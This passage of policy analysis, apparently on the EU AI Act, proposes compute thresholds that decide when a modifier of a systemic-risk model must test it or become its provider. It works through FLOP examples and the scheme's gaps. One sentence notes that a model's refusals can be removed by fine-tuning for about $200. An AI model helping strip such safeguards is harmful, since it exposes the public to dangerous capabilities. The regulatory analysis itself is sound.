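1. The developer of a systemic-risk model fine-tunes it for dangerous tasks, using up to a stated amount of compute, and publishes that amount.
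2. A modifier who stays below that amount doesn't have to test anything. One who exceeds it runs quick tests. The count includes all the training since the last fully assessed version, whoever did it.
3. If the results are clearly higher than that version's, the modifier carries out a full assessment and takes on the duties of a provider.

Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer tested modifications of up to 10^24. Removing the refusals for $200 takes far less compute than that, so the original developer should already have assessed the effect. A company that adds 2 × 10^24 would have to run quick tests, even though that is only 4% of the original compute. Under the one-third test, it could use up to 1.7 × 10^25 without testing.

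Model A needs a slightly different trigger, because its developer stayed below 10^25 FLOP and had no duty to assess systemic risk. The quick tests could become due when B's training pushes the total past 10^25. B would then have to show that its version is well behind the most advanced models. If B had trained on general text, this would probably be easy, and nothing more would be required. If B's reinforcement learning had produced an exceptionally capable model, B would be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

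The first step depends on the original developer's skill. If the developer fine-tunes the model badly, it will report that modifications up to 10^24 FLOP are harmless when they aren't, and modifiers will rely on that. A modifier with unusual data could also add a dangerous skill using far less compute than the published amount. A small distilled model could have a dangerous skill too, and might never reach the compute filter. The Commission would still need its power to designate individual models, and some way of learning about them.
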